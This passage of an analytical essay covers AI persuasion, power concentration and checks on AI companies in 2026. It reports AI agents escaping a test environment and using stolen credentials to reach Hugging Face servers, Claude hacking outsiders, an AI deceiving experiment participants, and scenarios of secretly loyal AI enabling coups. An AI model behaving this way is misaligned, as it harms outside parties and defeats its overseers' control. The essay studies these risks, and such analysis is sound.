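After the first experiment, the AI told the misled participants that it had deceived them and rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Debunking made these posts considerably more accurate, while promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on them. This is hopeful for the second step of the two-step flow, but the posts were only an exercise and were not shared with participants' friends.

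### Voting advice in Japan

A chatbot can give bad advice without anyone telling it to. In the week before Japan's election on 8 February 2026, Hall and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 imaginary voters who varied in gender, region and views on 12 issues, such as defence spending, nuclear power and whether married couples may keep separate surnames. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search on, which party each voter should support.

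APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* found that changing a voter's position on an issue changed the chance that a model recommended a given party by 50 to 98 percentage points. Changing the voter's gender or region changed it by at most 7 points. Voters would want recommendations to depend on their views in this way, but all five models sent left-leaning voters overwhelmingly to the Japanese Communist Party, which held about 0.9% of seats in the lower house, even though other parties took similar positions on these issues. This wasn't simply a preference for the left, since three of the five models mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party when the researchers left out the voter's political views.

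Hall and Miyazaki think the explanation is what the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata*, on a website open to AI systems, but Japan's major news organisations block AI systems because of copyright concerns. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. When Hall and Miyazaki asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classified the major newspapers and television networks correctly every time, but often classified the party's site as news.

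The citations make this explanation plausible but don't prove it, since a model can cite a page that had little effect on its answer. The voters were also imaginary, so the experiment can't show whether the advice changed anyone's vote. Even so, it is a good example of a correction channel failing without anybody wanting it to. Reporters who might have challenged the party's claims were largely missing from the advice, but the newspapers were protecting their business, the party was publishing its views, and the AI companies had no obvious reason to promote Communism.

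Hall expects others to catch on and start writing web pages for AI systems to read, as they learned to write for search engines. That might end the Communist Party's advantage, but it would give voters more advertising without adding scrutiny.

### Why elites might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader without rivals who can easily change public opinion. In the model, the leader divides the public instead of building the largest possible majority.

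In each period the leader wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances that can change at random. The leader can enact a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. Let $p$ be the share that supports the first policy. The leader can change $p$ to $p'$ at a cost $c(p'-p)$, which rises faster and faster as the change gets larger. Enacting the policy they want is worth $H$ to the leader.

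A leader who has built 80% support for a policy will struggle to switch if circumstances make the other policy preferable, whereas with support at 50%, switching takes almost no persuasion. An evenly divided public therefore insures the leader against such changes, and a leader without rivals never moves opinion away from an even split. The easier persuasion becomes, the sooner opinion reaches that split.

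Now suppose a rival will take over next period and always wants the opposite policy. An even split is dangerous for the current leader, because the rival can use it just as easily. The leader may prefer to build a majority so large that overturning it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The largest change the rival would pay for is $\Delta$, where $c(\Delta) = H$, so the leader has to push support at least that far from 50%.

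The numbers in this example are invented. The right policy is worth 1, and changing opinion costs $25(p'-p)^2$, so $\Delta$ is 0.2 and a majority of 70% is safe. The leader starts with 60% support for the policy they want now and is equally likely to want either policy next period. The totals include 1 for getting the right policy now.

| Support the leader chooses | Cost now | Expected value next period, same leader | Total | Expected value next period, rival in power | Total |
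|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 57% | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.92 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 60% (no change) | 0 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The leader without a rival does best by paying to shrink the majority that already agrees with them from 60% to 57%, and the leader who expects to hand over power by raising it to 70%.

But the semi-lock works only while persuasion is expensive. If the same changes cost one twenty-fifth as much, a rival could split a unanimous public evenly at a cost of 0.25, and no majority would be safe. When Kunievsky solved the two-leader model numerically over a long period, very cheap persuasion again led to an even split. If AI makes persuasion cheap enough, competition between elites may stop producing cohesive opinion.

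Neither outcome is good for correcting errors. Under a semi-lock, a new leader who discovers that a popular belief is wrong may find it too hard to change. A divided public is easy to sway, whether the new belief is right or wrong. The model has no term for which policy the evidence supports.

These results depend on the assumption that opinion stays where the leader puts it. The persuasion experiments suggest that most of a change fades within months, so a real leader would have to keep persuading people. The results also depend on the assumption that only the person in power can change opinion, which leaves out critics, newspapers and friends. "Polarization" here means an even split on one question, and people can be split this way and still get on well. Kunievsky offers no data on whether any government has behaved in the way the model describes.

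The model's most important assumption is that the leader needs a majority. A narrow group that could govern without anyone's consent would have no reason in this model to spend anything on public opinion. The model therefore fits a country where AI has made persuasion cheap but elections still matter. It suggests that needing the public's support can lead elites to shape public opinion instead of responding to it.

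### Past the gatekeepers, or a direct line for owners?

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI could give ordinary citizens easy access to knowledge that used to require time and expertise. They could check a politician's claim against the evidence, or against what the same politician said last year, without waiting for a journalist. Politicians who expected this would have more reason to avoid bad arguments. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge about as much as searching the web. Another example is Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

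If this happened widely, outsiders could correct elites more easily. A critic with no standing would no longer need an editor to notice a good argument, provided chatbots identified it. But matching a web search is a modest achievement, and Page adds the condition that AI companies must have little central influence over their models' answers.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues explain that if that condition fails, a company that supplies persuasive AI could influence every debate without joining any of them. Even if every party and charity could use the same AI, the company could decide which positions it would argue for.

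Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks such fears are exaggerated. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he points out that deeply held political views are hard to change, that people discount sources they distrust, and that a persuasive message still has to get someone's attention. These are good reasons to doubt that a campaign's chatbot could swing an election, since few people will choose to argue with one for nine minutes. They are weaker reasons to trust the owner of an assistant that people already consult every day, because that owner has their attention and often their trust. Simon worries more that governments and the media will erode trust in institutions by using AI carelessly. If they do, people might also stop believing accurate corrections from those institutions.

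The same experiments are compatible with both Page's hopes and the fears about owners, and which comes true depends partly on who sets the models' behaviour. The instruction to be accurate made a large difference in the conspiracy experiments, and a company can add or remove such an instruction without telling anyone. Vargiu and Nai suggest requiring companies to disclose what they train their models to do. Hall has built a prototype in which users write the principles for their own voting adviser. Under Hall's own principles, the adviser would accept the user's values but check candidates' claims against their records, which current models rarely do.

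Competition between chatbots helps only if they make different mistakes. In Japan, three companies' models gave left-leaning voters the same questionable advice, probably because they had used the same websites. A voter who checked one chatbot's advice against another's would have become more confident in it. Correlated judges pose the same problem for leaders. The number of companies matters less than whether their models draw on different sources and are controlled by different people. A freely available model that anyone can modify would add some independence, but only if people used it.

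Users also need some way to compare answers, because they are poor at spotting false ones. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Participants who had been misled about conspiracy theories changed their minds only after researchers arranged a second conversation for them. Outside an experiment, that second opinion has to come from a rival chatbot, a newspaper or a friend.

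Dutch and German voters can already check voting advice against non-partisan websites, which compare a voter's views with the parties' positions on a standard list of questions. Hall reports that the Dutch site had nearly 7 million users in the week before the 2017 election, and the German one had more than 21 million in 2021. If AI systems could read these sites' data, a party would gain less from having the only newspaper open to them.

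Asking a chatbot also leaves a record, unlike most conversations with a neighbour. In Page's pessimistic scenario, a government assigns an AI agent to watch every citizen, including what they ask their chatbots. East Germany's secret police needed about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants, and AI could do the same work at a fraction of the cost. Under such a government, people might stop asking questions that would reveal their doubts, much as Chinese social media users censor their own posts. Chatbots, however accurate, could not then correct the beliefs that people were afraid to question.

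## AI companies and governments in 2026

AI seems most likely to empower company leaders and heads of government, and both still depend on people who can refuse. A company that wanted to change what its chatbot tells millions of people would need some of its staff to make the change, and any of them could object or call a journalist. About 5,300 founders and employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had stakes in the company when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). A president needs far more people, from soldiers to tax officials.

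### How replacing staff removes critics

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes how that dependence could end. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. A leader with such systems could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI loyal to one person. After a coup, the leader could also replace the people who had helped with it.

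Staff who disagree with a leader can argue, refuse to act or tell someone outside the organization. AI could partly replace the arguing, but a leader has to ask it for objections that a colleague might raise unprompted.

Refusal is harder to replace, and a leader might not need to automate much of a workforce to overcome it. As an invented example, let $r$ be the share of human staff who would refuse an unlawful order, and $k$ the share of the whole workforce that must obey for the order to succeed. If AI systems that always obey make up a share $a$ of the workforce, the order succeeds when

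$$1-(1-a)\,r \ge k, \quad\text{or}\quad a \ge 1-\frac{1-k}{r}.$$

If a leader needs 70% of staff to obey an order and 40% of people would refuse, the order fails with an all-human workforce. It succeeds if the leader replaces a quarter of the staff with AI that always obeys. If 60% would refuse, the leader has to replace half.

Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, though, so the outcome would depend on whoever had trained it. Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties for this reason. A chief executive with a loyal AI workforce could direct it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal too, and that generation would design its successors. Military robots built this way might pass every security test and still later take part in a coup.

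An employee who learns of such a plan can tell a friend, a regulator or a rival company. AI agents leave logs, but the company owns them. If AI also writes the incident reports and answers the auditors' questions, board members, investors and regulators will learn only what the leader is willing to tell them. The company need not have bad intentions at the start, because it could cut the number of skilled engineers simply to save money.

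Automation could also make an AI company easier to seize. A government that took one over today would need the company's researchers to keep working, but if the company were fully automated, the government might need only the data centres and passwords.

So far this is a forecast. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a critic's list, according to which Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. That still leaves people leading about three-quarters. AI can also make each remaining employee more productive, which gives companies a reason to hire more people for a while. A company could use cheap AI labour to audit its own decisions more thoroughly than human staff ever did, but only if its leaders chose to.

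### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. In its account, people keep economies and governments working roughly in their interests both explicitly, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because they are needed. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey most laws without police watching. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to serve people who mostly earn their money by working.

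The paper attributes much of modern politics to this dependence. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers built schools and extended political rights. According to the paper, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. This is good evidence that people eventually gain influence when states need them, but it can take a very long time. Mao's government depended on peasants for nearly all its food and still let millions of them starve.

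Competition could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them, and a state that protects human jobs may fall behind one that does not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, as can happen with governments funded by oil. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend some of the money lobbying against any law that might slow this process.

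Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas which badly harm their believers have tended to die out, because communities that hold them lose to others. If AI systems could create, spread and sustain an ideology, it would no longer need healthy human believers and could do much more damage before it disappeared.

AI-driven power concentration would remove a real but weak check on error. The check works only when a belief harms the people who hold it. Slavery lasted for centuries in part because it enriched the people who believed in it and harmed others.

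In some of these scenarios, AI systems rather than a narrow group of people come to make most of the important decisions, and nominal leaders have about as little influence as anyone else. Critics could then persuade every president and chief executive and still change very little. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped at systems that needed skilled people to supervise them, those people would keep much of their leverage.

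### How likely is rule by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

The figure is conditional on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arriving this century and on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Someone who put the chance of both at 60% would get an overall risk of about 14% from these routes. The figure excludes futures in which AI escapes everyone's control.

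The ranges around the 23% are wide, and nonplus openly says the figure mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose contradictions, but it doesn't add evidence, so the number is best read as one informed person's opinion.

More than half of the estimated risk comes from routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. nonplus considers two of these the most likely: an autocracy could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's elected leader could join forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus thinks these are less likely because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher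 Rose Hadshar discussed one such scenario, in which one company's executives come to dominate the United States and then the world.

If that is right, regulating AI companies would address only part of the problem and could make another part worse, because the power that lets a government restrain a company also lets a president take it over or make a deal with it.

The routes would also affect how societies correct their beliefs in different ways. An autocracy that won the race would still have its censors and frightened officials. An elected leader and a company's executives would start with different colleagues, different sources of information and probably some different beliefs.

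### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI companies closely, had been sceptical of such reports, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this one revealed some alarming things the company did not have to disclose.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed the section on misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate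 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring, and could not have known it.

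Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But they worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Later reviewers had much more access. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

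METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the new openness. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

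Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous in other hands. But a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is better because METR has no product to sell, but still far short of being able to check the evidence themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, which makes additional readers especially useful.

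These reviews let outside reasoning reach Anthropic. They do not make it costly for the company to ignore what it hears.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR also investigated an incident for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. METR released a detailed report in late August.

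On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports sharply different accounts from the two sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

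Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

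OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe happened than on what actually happened. An employee who thinks Korbak lost his job for being too frank with METR will probably be less frank with METR. The three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement.

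The case is also evidence that human staff still provide a way to correct mistakes. Within days of three people losing their jobs, readers around the world knew about it, had heard their side and could ask OpenAI for an explanation. If AI agents had been doing the same work, the company could have changed their instructions, and no one would have posted a letter.

### The government's early look at new models

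The US government has gained more influence over AI companies than any reviewer has. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare describes this as a de facto licensing system in its title.

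These events support nonplus's claim that a government can stop a company. No AI company in 2026 could ignore the US government the way Putin could ignore a retired colonel. But officials who can see the most capable models a month early and hold back the ones they dislike also gain an advantage over everyone else, including Congress.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether officials use the AI testing framework well. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping some tests secret is reasonable, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But that doesn't justify withholding basic information such as who runs the tests, what counts as failing and how a company can appeal. Without it, a critic can't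 tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed the president.

### Anthropic's staff expect more than the public does

People can use their leverage before they lose it only if they expect to lose it. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and US adults in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly about how fast it will improve.

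In this case, the public has not taken its beliefs from the relevant elite. That might be healthy scepticism, because AI company staff profit if others believe them, and they spend their days among people who agree with them. But they also see unreleased models. If they are right, most citizens have less time than they expect, and may not ask for safeguards until they have less power to insist on them.

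### Who can still impose costs

Power is still fairly widely spread in 2026. 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger of concentrated power seriously, points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, that global income inequality is falling, and that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. An AI company has to take account of competitors, journalists, courts, investors and more than one government.

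Critics can sometimes get an answer, too. In October Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, published nine complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters Calvin raised better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; Anthropic had later walked the letter back. Another was a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law.

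Amodei did not concede on strategy. He described several of the complaints as ordinary business, and he defended a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model and supporting a California safety law. Still, Calvin, an outsider with no power over Anthropic, got a serious public reply and some concessions about how the company had dealt with Washington. That is more than we would expect from Hanson's account of how high-status people treat critics, although Calvin had readers whose opinion Anthropic cares about.

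Investors are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock listing, the largest ever by proceeds. A listed company has to publish information about its business, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. But they will mostly ask about profits, and may object to a costly delay that safety researchers want.

The listing also affects employees. Herbst reports that founders and staff held shares worth $433 billion at the end of the first day of trading, an average of about $82 million each. Most will have far less, because founders hold so much. Wealthy employees can afford to resign on principle, but they lose money if they give a public warning that lowers the share price.

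Competition exposes AI companies to outside pressure but also makes them secretive. A dismissed researcher can go to a rival, and customers can leave a company they distrust. However, Anthropic hid evidence from the public so that other developers could not use it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to push human decision-makers aside.

Generals, judges, senators and the owners of every other large company would also become much less important if 25 people controlled the future, and these elites have armies, courts and money with which to resist. This is probably the best reason for optimism. But they would have to notice in time and act together, which is harder if each of them hopes to be among the 25. Davidson and colleagues warn that a few officials or executives could get exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion and cyber attack, and use it to gain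 power step by step. Other elites might then not learn how far behind they were until it was very difficult to resist.

### Which channels the proposals protect

Giving several institutions access to the strongest models would help rivals stay able to act. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best systems with several stakeholders, and Hadshar wants more than one branch of government to have them. A legislature with the same AI as the president could examine an emergency decree within hours, and a court could check the evidence behind it. Sharing a model with Congress is much safer than letting anyone download it, since Amodei says Anthropic has detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

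Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's AI with hidden loyalties could control the whole state. This offers less protection than it seems to if the suppliers' models make the same mistakes, as AI judges often do.

Legal protection for employees who disclose dangers would keep information flowing out of companies. The OpenAI case suggests that a general right to speak up may not be enough, because a company can still say that it fired someone for mishandling secrets. A law could name bodies, such as a regulator or an accredited reviewer, to which staff may give confidential safety information. But the law would protect fewer people as AI replaced staff. Companies might then have to guarantee that enough humans understood and approved each important change, or let AI auditors report directly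 to someone outside the company. An AI auditor trained by the company it audits would first need an independent check for secret loyalties.

Independent review also gets information out of companies, and it is more developed than most of these ideas because METR has already tried it. Its main weaknesses are that the company controls redactions and that the findings carry no consequences. A third party could rule on disputed redactions. A government could require a company to respond to serious findings before releasing its next model, but that would again depend on officials using their power fairly.

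Hadshar also favours AI tools that help people make sense of the world. A local newspaper could use them to read a 186-page risk report, compare it with last year's and ask why a commitment had disappeared. They would improve outsiders' criticism and help other elites notice a shift in power early. But the tools can't make anyone listen to the criticism, and their owners could influence what they reveal.

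All these measures work better against a plot than against gradual change. If thousands of companies replace their staff for ordinary commercial reasons, whistleblowers have nothing to expose and auditors find no secret loyalties. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

### Keeping power among people who disagree

Outside critics matter less if the people in power already disagree with one another about what is right. Forethought tries to estimate how many powerholders the world would need for such disagreement to lead to a very good future. In its main model, a few people are committed to using most of their resources to pursue the correct values, and a few rivals want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else cares mainly about things closer to home and leaves the vast resources of distant space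 to these two groups, who share them. The value of the future is the committed group's share, $B/(B+R)$, where $B$ is the number of committed people and $R$ the number of rivals.

If one person in 10,000 is committed and one in 10,000 is a rival, the average result with $N$ powerholders is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-0.0002)^N\right].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the group contains at least one person of either kind, and it is halved because the two kinds are equally common. Forethought also warns that some rare powerholders might destroy everything, or threaten to, and that a larger group is more likely to contain one. The last column below uses an assumed rate of one such person in a million, which is within Forethought's guessed range.

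| Powerholders | Average value, nobody destructive | Average value, one in a million destructive |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

By this measure, 24 rulers would be a disaster even if all were decent people, because almost certainly none of them would care enough about getting morality right. Forethought concludes from several such models that the best number of rulers is between 10,000 and a million, but guesses that the true figure is higher because the models leave out some considerations. It therefore argues that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing rising wealth inequality, which would still leave many people with some power.

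Another model concerns bargaining. Suppose everyone values a shared good, such as preventing cruelty, only a thousandth as much as a private project of their own. No one acting alone will contribute to the shared good. If $N$ people agree to contribute one unit each, each person gains $N/1000$ in return, so the deal is worthwhile once at least 1,000 people join. A group of 24 people with the same values would spend everything on their own projects.

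All these numbers are rough guesses, based on the assumption that a president's inner circle is as varied as a random sample of humanity. The argument also depends on some values being correct, and a reader who doubts that will find the table less alarming.

The part of the argument most relevant to correcting beliefs is that powerholders who differ can challenge one another as equals and can champion unusual moral views that outsiders might lack the resources or standing to get anyone to consider. A single ruler could partly make up for the lack of other powerholders by ordering AI systems to build the best case for every moral view humans have ever held. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do so.

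Diversity helps in this way only if the powerful keep talking to one another, and not just to friends and flattering AI. Forethought thinks much of the benefit could come from having two ideologically uniform groups in power instead of one, as in a joint coup by a company and a government. On that view, an alliance between an elected leader and an AI company, one of the two routes nonplus considers most likely, would be less bad than a takeover by either alone, as long as neither could get rid of the other.
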